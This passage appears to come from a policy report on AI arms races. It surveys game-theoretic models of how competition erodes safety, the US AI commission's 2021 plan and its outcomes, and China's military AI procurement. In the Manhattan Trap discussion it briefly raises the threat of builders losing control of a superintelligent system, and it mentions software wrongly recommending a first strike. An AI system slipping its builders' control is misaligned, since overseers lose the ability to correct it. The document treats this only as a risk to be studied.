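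The model's two states learn as the race goes on. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and at level 3 the technology is completely safe. Before that, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At level 2 it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster harms both states and is worse for each than losing the race.

A state at level 1 can compete only with a technology it barely understands. At level 2, it can get the same performance from a version it knows well. In one of the paper's examples, the poorly understood technology carries an 11% chance of disaster and the familiar version a 1% chance. So a gap is more dangerous than a tie when the laggard badly wants to avoid losing and its cruder technology has a decent chance of working. If either condition fails, the laggard waits, and catching up then raises the risk. The paper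 compares this to a footrace in which runners who are far behind give up and runners who are level race honestly, but a runner slightly behind may be tempted to cut a corner.

Making the technology safer can also increase the overall risk of disaster. With enmity at 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, they use it only if they are tied at level 2, and above 20% they don't use it until one of them has mastered it. An improvement that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start using a version they had avoided. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a modest safety improvement until it has become a large one.

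That advice applies only where fear of accidents is holding states back. If states are hostile enough to field the dangerous version anyway, making it safer reduces the risk. In this model, as in the older one, greater enmity never lowers the risk.

### Whether rivals should see each other's progress

Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than willingness to take risks. Their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

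| Teams | *e* | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Teams are safest in every row when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Without such knowledge, teams choose their level of safety for the average case.

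More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that rivals should not hide their progress, although the 2013 model might seem to imply that they should. The results differ because competitors in the newer models can respond to what they see, whereas the teams in the 2013 model choose once. Both papers are about firms, but they propose that the results may also apply to the United States and China.

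The earlier of the two, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that each firm can permanently stop development, and that only further development creates new danger. Once the danger is high compared with the profit, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can immediately see that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows the other will follow. If they find out too slowly, it can be rational for neither to ever stop, in which case disaster is certain.

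The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts that the other is not a fanatic that will never stop. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end. With a lot of trust, two rational firms almost always stop. Faster detection does not always help, because a firm that will quickly learn of a rival's decision may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

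*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and later resume, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Danger arises only when the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, firms race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety research without any government forcing them to. At levels in between, either pattern can last. Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year when both firms go at full speed, that safety research moves half as fast, and that being ahead of safety research carries a constant risk of disaster. If that risk exceeds 5% a year, both firms do better by staying level with safety research than by racing forever. Keeping pace is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

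Learning how strong a rival is can tempt a state to gamble, while seeing whether the rival has slowed down makes it safer for the state to slow down too. Inspections meant to check for a slowdown will often also reveal the rival's strength, so governments may not be able to learn one without the other.

There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which each player chooses every round between a safe move, worth 1 step, and an unsafe one, worth 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each. The player in front at the end wins a prize, but every unsafe move increases a player's own chance of losing everything. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players were much more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent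 had done so. Raising the maximum chance of losing everything to 60% or 90% had a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant in the same analysis. This fits the claim that competition reduces safety, even when the danger falls on the player who takes the risk. However, the experiment may not predict how governments behave, because its players did not answer to generals, voters or an army.

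### Whether both sides would rather stop

People who say that a race is inevitable often have the Prisoner's Dilemma in mind. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt that Jervis described. Their illustrative payoffs to one state are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
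| State races | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back, a state gets 10 by also holding back and 2 by racing. If the rival races, racing is slightly better than holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and both states prefer the first. Replacing the 2 with any number above 10 would turn the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The argument therefore depends on the claim that winning alone is worth little. Katzke and Futerman defend this claim using a premise that supporters of a race already accept, that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other military. A rival that believes this may attack the project before it is finished. The builders could also lose control of a system stronger than their own armed forces. Even if they keep control, the few people in charge could use the system to overthrow democracy at home. All three dangers grow with the military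 advantage that makes winning attractive.

The payoffs also determine how much trust is necessary. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This supports the paper's claim that verification could be far from perfect. But if winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back. The 2 is illustrative, and a government that expects to control its own superintelligence would choose a much larger number.

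Another example in the paper shows how a careful government might still race. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that if it does not build, there is a 20% chance that China will. It regards Chinese dominance and a Chinese loss of control as equally disastrous. A government concerned only with national survival would then build, unless an agreement could bring the 20% below 10%. Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement is possible because the necessary data centres would be hard to hide. They do not think one is possible for AI in general, which includes most military AI, because military and civilian uses are too alike and too widespread.

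Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes the idea that a sufficiently terrible risk will make states stop. In this model the race is already under way. Let *V* be the value of winning, *I* the cost of deploying the system, π the chance that it works safely and *D* the cost of a disaster to each side. When the winner takes everything:

- the side that deploys first gets π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
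- the side that waits gets −(1 − π)*D*, because the disaster hits it too

Subtracting the second from the first leaves π*V* − *I*, because the disaster term cancels out. Each side therefore deploys once *V* exceeds *I*/π, even though it can expect a net gain only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

With *I* = 1, π = 0.8 and *D* = 20, a state deploys once the prize is worth 1.25, but on average it loses by deploying until the prize is worth 6.25. If *D* rises to 100, the break-even value rises to 26.25, but the state still deploys at 1.25. Fear can even make a state deploy sooner if it thinks its rival is more careless. If each side puts its own chance of success at 80% and the other's at 75%, with *D* = 20, the prize value at which it deploys falls from 1.25 to zero.

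One remedy in the model is a penalty of 2*D* on whoever deploys an unsafe system, though Tan admits nobody could pay it if *D* means global ruin. The other is to share the prize. In the example above, promising the loser about 44% of it would delay deployment until the gain justified the combined danger to both sides.

The cancellation assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, so a side faces the same chance of disaster whether or not it waits. This leaves out the case in which both wait. Tan contrasts this analysis with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, in which states choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from a misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of going first. Optimists and pessimists therefore disagree mostly about whether the rival has already committed itself, a question that can't be settled by mathematics but might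 be settled by intelligence about the rival.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that allows for both possibilities. Each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses to take full precautions. The paper bases the 15% on surveys of AI researchers and measures the cost of losing control, *C*, against the benefit of a safe victory, which it sets at 1. Its formulas give the following thresholds for two equally capable states.

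| Conditions | A mutual pause can last if *C* is above | Each state pauses even if its rival races if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, capability largely decides who wins | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty about who wins | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if they think losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 they pause even without trust. A smaller prize or a less predictable race makes a pause easier.

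A lead in capability can prevent a joint pause. Suppose *C* is 2, high enough for equally capable states to pause together. If one state is ahead by 0.2 under the conditions in the first row, it pauses whatever the other does, but the laggard races to overtake it and would stop only if *C* were above about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". American opponents of a pause fear this outcome, though in the model it arises because the laggard does not fear the technology enough.

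Two features make the paper more hopeful. First, its "pause" means full precautions, after which one of the states still wins safely, whereas an indefinite ban would offer neither state that prize. Second, the paper argues that fear of losing control is growing, citing public statements, polls and government summits from 2023 to 2025. Hegseth's strategy of January 2026, which ranks slowness as the greater danger, suggests that not all governments have moved in that direction.

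### How much of the pressure comes from competition

Even a developer with no rivals has some reason to hurry, because people prefer to have benefits sooner. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate this impatience from the effects of competition. The model has three AI companies and covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, racing companies take 18 months to cross this period and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk is 6%.

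Gan asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a company will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of disaster when that probability is small. Under the common rule, 0.25 percentage points is enough. A racing company holds out for about 8.3, which breaks down as follows:

- 0.25 points come from impatience.
- 0.5 points come from the fact that each company counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds.
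- 7.5 points come from the contest for commercial leadership.

The two effects of competition multiply each other, so the share of the risk reduction that comes from removing the contest depends on which effect is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the possible reduction. If companies first have to count all the hazard they create, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%, but it drops to 44% if the original risk of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%.

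These figures are less certain than their precision suggests. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies devote half their computing power to making AI more capable, then set the strength of the contest so that the model produced that share. The 7.5-point figure largely follows from this assumption.

The results on restraint are more useful for the argument between countries. In the model, if one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Requiring more safety work also helps only partly. When every company raises the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the companies also race harder, and the risk falls to 54%.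 For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before.

### What the models leave out

The original model assumes that each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. If a team's score is instead *c* − *ks*, where *k* is the speed lost for each unit of safety, the same derivation gives the leader a safety level of Δ/(*ke*), up to a maximum of 1. Halving *k* therefore raises the leader's safety level as much as doubling the lead. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 80% to 60%.

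This matters when rivals share safety research. A leader that shares a more efficient way of testing lowers *k* for both sides, and can then take more safety precautions without losing its lead. Teams in the 2013 model cannot do this, because each chooses only how much of its own speed to give up. The warning from Stafford and colleagues still applies, since a rival might use the shared method to deploy a system it had been afraid to use.

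Sometimes *k* may be zero or even negative, because safety work improves performance. For example, more testing beforehand might have kept the US Army's Patriot system in use in Iraq. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) similarly argue that companies should treat checking what AI does as a "primary production technology", because output that nobody can verify is worth little. They do not model a race, but if they are right and the same holds for armed forces, speed and safety conflict less than is often supposed, to a degree that depends on the weapon.

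Most of the models also assume a single prize, and the race ends when one side wins it. Armed forces compete in drones, intelligence, cyber operations and logistics at once, so coming second in one of them is still worth something. In Tan's model, a side that would still receive half the prize if it lost has no reason to deploy first. A contest that never ends also gives each side time to respond to the other's behaviour, which makes restraint possible in Fudenberg and Koh's work.

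The last gap is military use short of superintelligence, where an accident usually hurts the side that fields the weapon. Suppose a failed AI harms only the team that built it and leaves its rival as well off as if the rival had won. The laggard then has less reason to gamble, since it benefits when the leader fails. Letting the leader win is worth 1 − *se* to the laggard, and the leader can set its safety at (1 + Δ)/(1 + *e*), again up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the risk is 40% instead of 80%. Competition reduces safety much less in this case, but it still makes both sides less careful, as Stafford and colleagues also found when they changed their own model in this way.

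Some military systems do not fit that description. Stafford and colleagues give the example of software that analyses intelligence, wrongly concludes that an attack is coming and recommends striking first. Both countries would suffer from that mistake, so the 80% figure, which assumes a shared disaster, is more relevant to software of this kind.

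## The US AI commission's 2021 investment and talent plan, and what came of it

The formal models treat a lead as a single number, but a government that wants one has to decide what to buy. The most complete official US plan came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was its chair, and Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defense, was its vice chair. The 15 members published a 750-page report in March 2021. Peterson (2021), writing for the American Institute of Physics, noted that the report's spending targets went well beyond those of an AI law Congress had just passed.

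In its *Final Report*, NSCAI said it thought China had "the might, talent, and ambition" to become the world leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. The commission warned that American forces could lose their technical advantage over the same period unless they adopted AI faster. It argued that even a country that wanted only to defend itself would need AI, because people could not keep up with AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile attacks without it.

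The commission also asserted that advances in AI build on themselves and give the first mover large advantages. This is the weakest step in its argument, because the histories that Horowitz and Ding studied suggest that spreading a technology widely usually matters more than having it first. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work answered such doubts with Henry Kissinger's remark that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least. That is a fair reason for acting early, but the Gaither panel could have given the same reason in 1957, when it asked for 600 missiles.

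The commission wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defines this as troops having basic digital literacy, and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The definition contains no numbers, so nobody could say exactly when the forces had met it. The commission asked the Pentagon to set its own performance goals by the end of 2021.

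### What the commission wanted to buy

The commission's largest request was for research funding. Civilian agencies had spent just under $1 billion on AI research in fiscal 2020, and the commission wanted them to double the amount every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. That would have been close to federal spending on biomedical research. The commission also wanted total federal research spending to be at least 1% of GDP. It had peaked at 1.86% in 1964, a few years after the missile-gap scare, and had fallen to 0.61% by 2017.

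NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* argued for public funding on the grounds that a few companies were narrowing the field. They worked mostly on machine learning and hired away people who might have tried other methods. Between 2004 and 2018, 131 AI professors left American universities for industry. Public money would sustain basic research and pay for a wider range of approaches. A national computing service would let researchers outside the big companies and elite universities run large experiments.

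The commission wanted the Pentagon to spend at least 3.4% of its budget on science and technology, the early research that leads to new weapons, up from 2.3%. At least $8 billion a year would go to AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence is Critical to National Security, Defense, U.S. Economy* (2021) by the Computing Research Association, which represents computer scientists. Schmidt and Work called the $40 billion they wanted for AI research "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow.

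But the commission thought that the greatest obstacle to readiness by 2025 was a shortage of skilled people in government. In NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government*, it argued that agencies which leave all technical work to contractors eventually cannot judge what the contractors are selling them. It proposed:

- a Digital Service Academy, modelled on the military academies, whose graduates would owe the government five years of service, as Federal News Network reported
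- a Digital Corps in each agency, which would manage technologists' careers as the Army's Medical Corps manages doctors'
- a civilian reserve of outside experts who would work for the government at least 38 days a year

The reserve could have brought people in within months, but an academy that opened in 2022 with a four-year degree would not have graduated its first class until 2026, after the commission's deadline. The commission thought low pay deterred technologists less than the belief, often correct, that a government job would not give them meaningful work or modern tools.

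Immigration was the quickest way to enlarge the national supply of AI talent. The number of American-born students in AI doctoral programmes had not grown since 1990, according to NSCAI's *The Talent Competition*, and better schools would take many years to change that. The commission therefore wanted to give a green card (permanent residence) to every vetted foreigner who earned a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) at an American university and had a job offer in one of those fields. It also wanted to double the 140,000 green cards available each year through employment. It argued that other countries would find this advantage harder to copy than money or hardware. Immigration can also widen America's lead by drawing researchers away from rivals such as China.

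The last big item was chips. A single plant 110 miles from China made the vast majority of the most advanced ones. To keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China, the commission wanted about $35 billion in federal money and incentives for American factories, and export controls on chip-making equipment, coordinated with allies.

Most of the plan gave China little to fear. Like the radars and intelligence that the Gaither panel wanted, more doctoral students and university computers would help the United States whatever its rival did. But the chip target depended on China's progress, so each Chinese advance would call for more American spending or tighter restrictions, and the restrictions would give China strong reason to build its own chip industry.

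### Testing and responsible use

The commission thought the country could have both speed and safety. Its *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* says that if AI systems often fail, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. The Patriot's withdrawal in 2003 had already shown how failures can take a system out of use.

The commission found that agencies had no common measures of whether an AI system would work as intended, and that existing testing and evaluation methods could not provide the necessary assurance. It asked for an "entirely new type" of testing that would continue once a system was in service, for more test ranges, and for ways for staff to report irresponsible development. It also wanted each military service and each department critical to national security to appoint a full-time senior official for responsible AI. In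 2021 only the Pentagon had one, and elsewhere volunteers usually did the job part-time.

The commission thought a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons was neither feasible nor in America's interest, but it feared that their unchecked use could accidentally escalate a crisis. It wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision, so this part of the plan succeeded with China.

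The plan's deadline could still conflict with its standard for testing. The commission told senior officials to "accept higher uncertainty and risk" in pursuing new technology, and it wanted AI in widespread use by 2025, though the tests for it did not yet exist. If the tests took too long, either the deadline would have to be extended or the standard lowered. The commission left users to judge how much confidence in a machine was enough. The Computing Research Association praised the report but thought it might overestimate how robust AI was, given that much of the technology did not yet work. If so, testing would take longer than the commission assumed, and the 2025 deadline was less realistic.

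Hegseth has since put the deadline first, judging slowness to be the greater risk and cutting the Pentagon's central testing office.

### What Congress and the White House did

| Recommendation | When the commission reported | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for civilian AI research by fiscal 2026 | Just under $1 billion (fiscal 2020) | About $3.3 billion (fiscal 2025) |
| 3.4% of the defence budget for science and technology | 2.3% | 2% (fiscal 2025 request) |
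| About $35 billion for chip factories | No money | $39 billion in grants, under a 2022 law |
| Digital Service Academy | Proposal | Congress has not created it |
| Part-time civilian reserve | Proposal | President ordered a version in June 2026, without its own funding |
| Double the employment-based green cards | 140,000 a year | Still 140,000 (2025) |
| Armed forces AI-ready by 2025 | Far from ready | Pentagon still writing basic AI training in December 2026 |

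The commission's proposals on chips made the most progress. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided more money for chip factories than the commission had asked for, and that October the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Some smaller research proposals also went ahead. The number of federally funded AI research institutes rose from seven in 2020 to 25 in 2023, and in January 2024 the National Science Foundation opened a pilot version of the shared computing service.

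The government missed the commission's main research target, which was to double spending on civilian AI research every year. That would have brought spending to $16 billion in fiscal 2025, but the government spent about a fifth of that, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Atlantic Council found that spending roughly tripled after 2020 but then stayed near $3.3 billion for four years. The 2022 law had authorised more, but Congress must pass a separate law to provide the money it authorises.

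Private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times the federal figure. CSIS argues that this money does not replace public research, because companies mostly fund late-stage work they can sell. It says they tend to underinvest in subjects whose benefits go largely to others, such as privacy, cybersecurity and interpretability (the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs). The last two are safety work, so by CSIS's argument the federal shortfall slowed research on controlling AI more than research on making it more capable, although the leading AI companies do fund some safety research themselves.

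Universities probably could not have used $32 billion well by 2026. The commission said that experts were scarce, so without more immigration much of the extra money would probably have raised the pay of people already in the field. But the effects of underfunding may not have appeared yet. The methods behind today's models came out of federally funded university laboratories, as the Atlantic Council points out, and took decades to become useful.

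### The Pentagon's AI workforce

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workforce or say which jobs needed AI skills, so it could not forecast how many people it would need. In August 2024 the Pentagon promised to label the relevant jobs in its records by September 2026 and finish the other steps by March 2027, but said it needed more money to do so. As of September 2025, it had given GAO no further update.

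By then the government was losing technical staff. More than 300,000 people left the federal government in 2025 as the Trump administration set out to shrink it, according to WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026). About 20,000 of them were technology workers. The administration stresses that most departures were not layoffs, but many who left told reporters they had quit under threat of dismissal or because of toxic workplaces, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026).

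The Pentagon's share is harder to judge. It lost 24,366 "technical" employees by the end of fiscal 2025 and 2,787 more in the following quarter, according to GAO data in Defense News' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers*. The government defines that category broadly. About 7,600 of those who left reportedly worked in information technology, but nobody can say how many knew about AI, because the Pentagon had never finished counting the staff who did. The administration also gutted two existing programmes for bringing technologists into government, the US Digital Corps and a software team called 18F, Fortune (2026) reported.

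In December 2025 it announced a replacement, the US Tech Force, which aims to recruit about 1,000 engineers for two-year terms. The target is ambitious by past standards. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year, and the Digital Corps had 70 fellows in its 2024 group, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. By late May 2026 the programme had hired about 200 people, but only about 10 had started work. FedScoop (2026) reported that its director said he wanted 300 to 500 by the end of the summer. In December, reaching 1,000 by the end of the year was still a goal, and the government was still short of technical experts, according to Curi (2026), in *The Trump administration is recruiting AI engineers to defend federal systems*.

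The Pentagon launched its own branch of the programme, War Force, to hire "hundreds" of software engineers, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to hire ‘hundreds’ of software engineers for 2-year tours*. It offers salaries of up to nearly $200,000 and may place recruits with individual military units, DefenseScoop reported. Working with a unit on a real problem is close to what the commission thought would attract technologists. But engineers on two-year tours are not a career service, and Schmidt and Work had specifically warned against adding a few posts for Silicon Valley technologists and considering the problem solved.

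Even if the Tech Force reaches 1,000 recruits, it will replace one in twenty of the technology workers who left in 2025. The loss of AI expertise is smaller than that ratio suggests, since a good machine-learning engineer may contribute more to an AI project than several people who maintained old databases. But the loss of knowledge about how the government's own systems work may be larger, because new recruits take a long time to acquire it.

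These shortages hurt safety as well as speed, because a military needs many of the same in-house experts to deploy AI and to check what suppliers deliver. *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that without its own experts the Pentagon will struggle to evaluate commercial models, manage their risks and keep control of them. The 2025 cuts therefore look like a mistake whether the concern is falling behind or racing, unless automation can replace the people who left. Hegseth expected it to make up for some of the losses. In a March 2025 memo, he planned to use automation to remove redundant work and to employ fewer civilians, with more resources where the Pentagon needed them most.

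### The reserve ordered in June 2026

Five years after the commission proposed a part-time reserve, the government still did not have one. In March, Mahmood (2026) asked Congress to create one. Mahmood wrote the paper, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. On 5 June, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered something similar to the proposed reserve.

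The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the government's personnel office 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of outside experts who would help when needed. The office could meet that deadline without recruiting anyone. The memorandum also directed agencies to use special hiring and pay powers for AI specialists, and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies the same 120 days to develop and introduce an AI curriculum for their staff.

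Congress has not funded the reserve or established it in law, so the next president could abolish it with a signature. ARI wants Congress to write a reserve into law and to give its members security clearances in advance, because an expert who waits months for clearance is little use in a crisis. It also wants higher pay limits, an AI career track in every service, and scholarships in return for government service. The last two resemble the commission's Digital Corps and academy.

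Training is also behind the commission's schedule. In December 2026, an official who runs a Pentagon security academy said the department was creating some "very basic" but compulsory AI training (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*). The commission had wanted basic digital literacy across the armed forces to be in place a year earlier.

### Foreign researchers

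Immigration was probably the cheapest part of the plan, but policy has moved in the opposite direction. *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy* (Neufeld, 2025) reports that the laws on permanent residence for skilled workers have barely changed since 1990, and that most of the 140,000 employment-based green cards go to workers' spouses and children. Employers seeking H-1Bs, the main temporary visas for skilled workers, register for more than three times as many as the government issues.

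In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on many new H-1B applications. A few weeks later China introduced a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers that does not require a job offer. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours faster innovation, warned in *China Welcomes STEM Talent While the United States Pushes It Away* (2025) that American and Chinese policy together gave foreign researchers, especially those with doctorates, a reason to leave the United States. This is a forecast about incentives and does not show how many AI researchers have left.

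The commission accepted part of the security argument for some restrictions. It wanted stronger visa vetting to prevent harmful research collaborations, but it also wanted the people who passed to stay. A high charge on employers does nothing to identify spies, and it burdens universities and small companies most.

### The members' commercial interests

Several commissioners worked for companies that stood to gain from the plan. Andrew Moore directed AI at Google's cloud business, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, and Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer. All four companies sell computing to the government. The commission recommended shared cloud computing for researchers, wider government use of AI, and federal purchases that would "create markets" for the technology. A critic can fairly compare these commissioners with the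 Air Force generals who promoted the missile gap.

In the commission's defence, much of what it wrote went against those companies' interests. It complained that "commercial agendas" were dictating the future of AI, asked for public money to counterbalance them, and rejected the idea that the government should outsource all its software development. Other members came from universities, government and the military. The business members had seen large organisations adopt AI, so they could tell that the government was slow.

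Their interests are a good reason to check the commission's claims about how much AI would do for an army and how soon, because suppliers tend to exaggerate both. But those interests don't justify dismissing the staffing proposals. The academy, the corps and the public research money would have made the government less dependent on technology companies, and these are largely the parts that Congress did not adopt.

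### The ten-year prediction

The commission wrote that China was capable of overtaking the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change, and that American forces "could" lose their advantage. This is more cautious than the prediction people often attribute to it, that the United States would probably lose its lead unless it acted. Even when the decade ends in 2031, the forecast will be hard to refute, because supporters can credit government action if the lead survives and blame inaction if it doesn't. It was also unclear how much of a lead the United States had to begin with, since Schmidt and Work already considered China "an AI peer in many areas".

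The commission also made a narrower claim that is easier to test, that an approach which relied too heavily on private companies to drive innovation "will not win this strategic competition". The government took roughly that approach to research funding. American companies still make the best frontier models, although Scharre puts the lead at only a few months. So far the claim looks wrong about frontier models, and the $32 billion was not necessary to stay in front. Private investment grew enormously after 2021, which changed the trends the warning depended on.

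For armed forces, the evidence is mixed. The Pentagon missed the 2025 goal on any reasonable reading, since it had not counted its AI specialists or written its basic AI training. Yet in 2026 American forces used commercial language models to plan strikes on Iran, so they could evidently use AI in a war without most of the reforms that the commission considered essential. But Iran is much weaker than China, and a campaign against it cannot show whether forces with so few AI specialists of their own could keep such systems working, or notice when they were wrong, against an enemy able to attack the software.

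## China's military AI and the size of the gap with the United States

China is the potential enemy American planners think about most, and its armed forces have publicly advertised for much of the AI they want. Outsiders can use those advertisements, satellite photographs and model scores to measure parts of the gap between the two countries. The results differ so much from part to part that no single figure can describe how far behind China is.

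### What "intelligentized" warfare means

Chinese leaders divide the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation brought modern machinery, informatisation connects it through networks and data, and intelligentisation adds AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that the PLA is now working on the second and third stages together. It wants to gather huge amounts of data and use AI to decide faster and strike more precisely. Its doctrine favours paralysing an enemy by hitting sensors, communications and command posts, and AI is meant to help find the weak points.

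The three researchers work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They collected more than 9,000 public requests from 2023 and 2024 in which the PLA asked companies for AI-related goods and services, translated them with a language model and checked a large share by hand. Among other things, the PLA wanted:

- software to recognise submarines from sonar data and help torpedoes home in on their targets
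- algorithms to work out satellites' orbits precisely enough to track them
- a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles
- tools to spot camouflaged soldiers
- a library for making deepfakes (convincing fake video and audio) from material in at least ten languages
- portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet

Most of the budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. None of the requests was for a major weapon. The requests are good evidence that the PLA is experimenting widely and quickly, but they do not show that anyone delivered a working product or that a unit uses it. The collection leaves out classified orders, and outsiders would struggle to check it because the documents are no longer online and the researchers withheld the references. Some of the satellite requests may not be about military targets,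 since the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that software detects.

The PLA is looking beyond its traditional suppliers because China's state arms companies have struggled with this technology. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US* reports that an earlier CSET study counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards to 1,560 organisations over the same two years. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that CSET researchers have also seen requests for DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and language models from leading Chinese AI companies. So the quality of China's commercial models matters to its army, as the quality of American ones does to the Pentagon.

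### What Chinese writers consider their weaknesses

Chinese military writers often bluntly criticize their own officers. The PLA press uses the slogan "five incapables" to describe some commanders, who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Probasco and colleagues think this is why decision-support systems matter so much to the PLA, which hopes software will make up for weak officers.

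In 2024 Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare for CSET. He found doubts that the PLA had good enough military data, sensors and communications networks, and worries about cyberattacks and about how to test AI systems well enough to trust them. Some of these complaints may be exaggerated, because an engineer who wants money for sensors has a reason to call the existing ones poor. But they resemble those made in 2021 by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which also found that nobody yet knew how to test such systems properly.

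Using AI to compensate for weak officers is dangerous because the officers who most need the software's advice are the least able to notice when it is wrong. Weak officers would give the PLA a reason to automate even if the United States had no military AI, so an agreement to slow the race would not remove that reason.

### Months behind in models

Most estimates of China's lag in frontier models measure open-weight models, which anyone can download along with their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, while the best American models are closed. These estimates leave out any better models that Chinese companies keep closed, as well as unreleased models in both countries.

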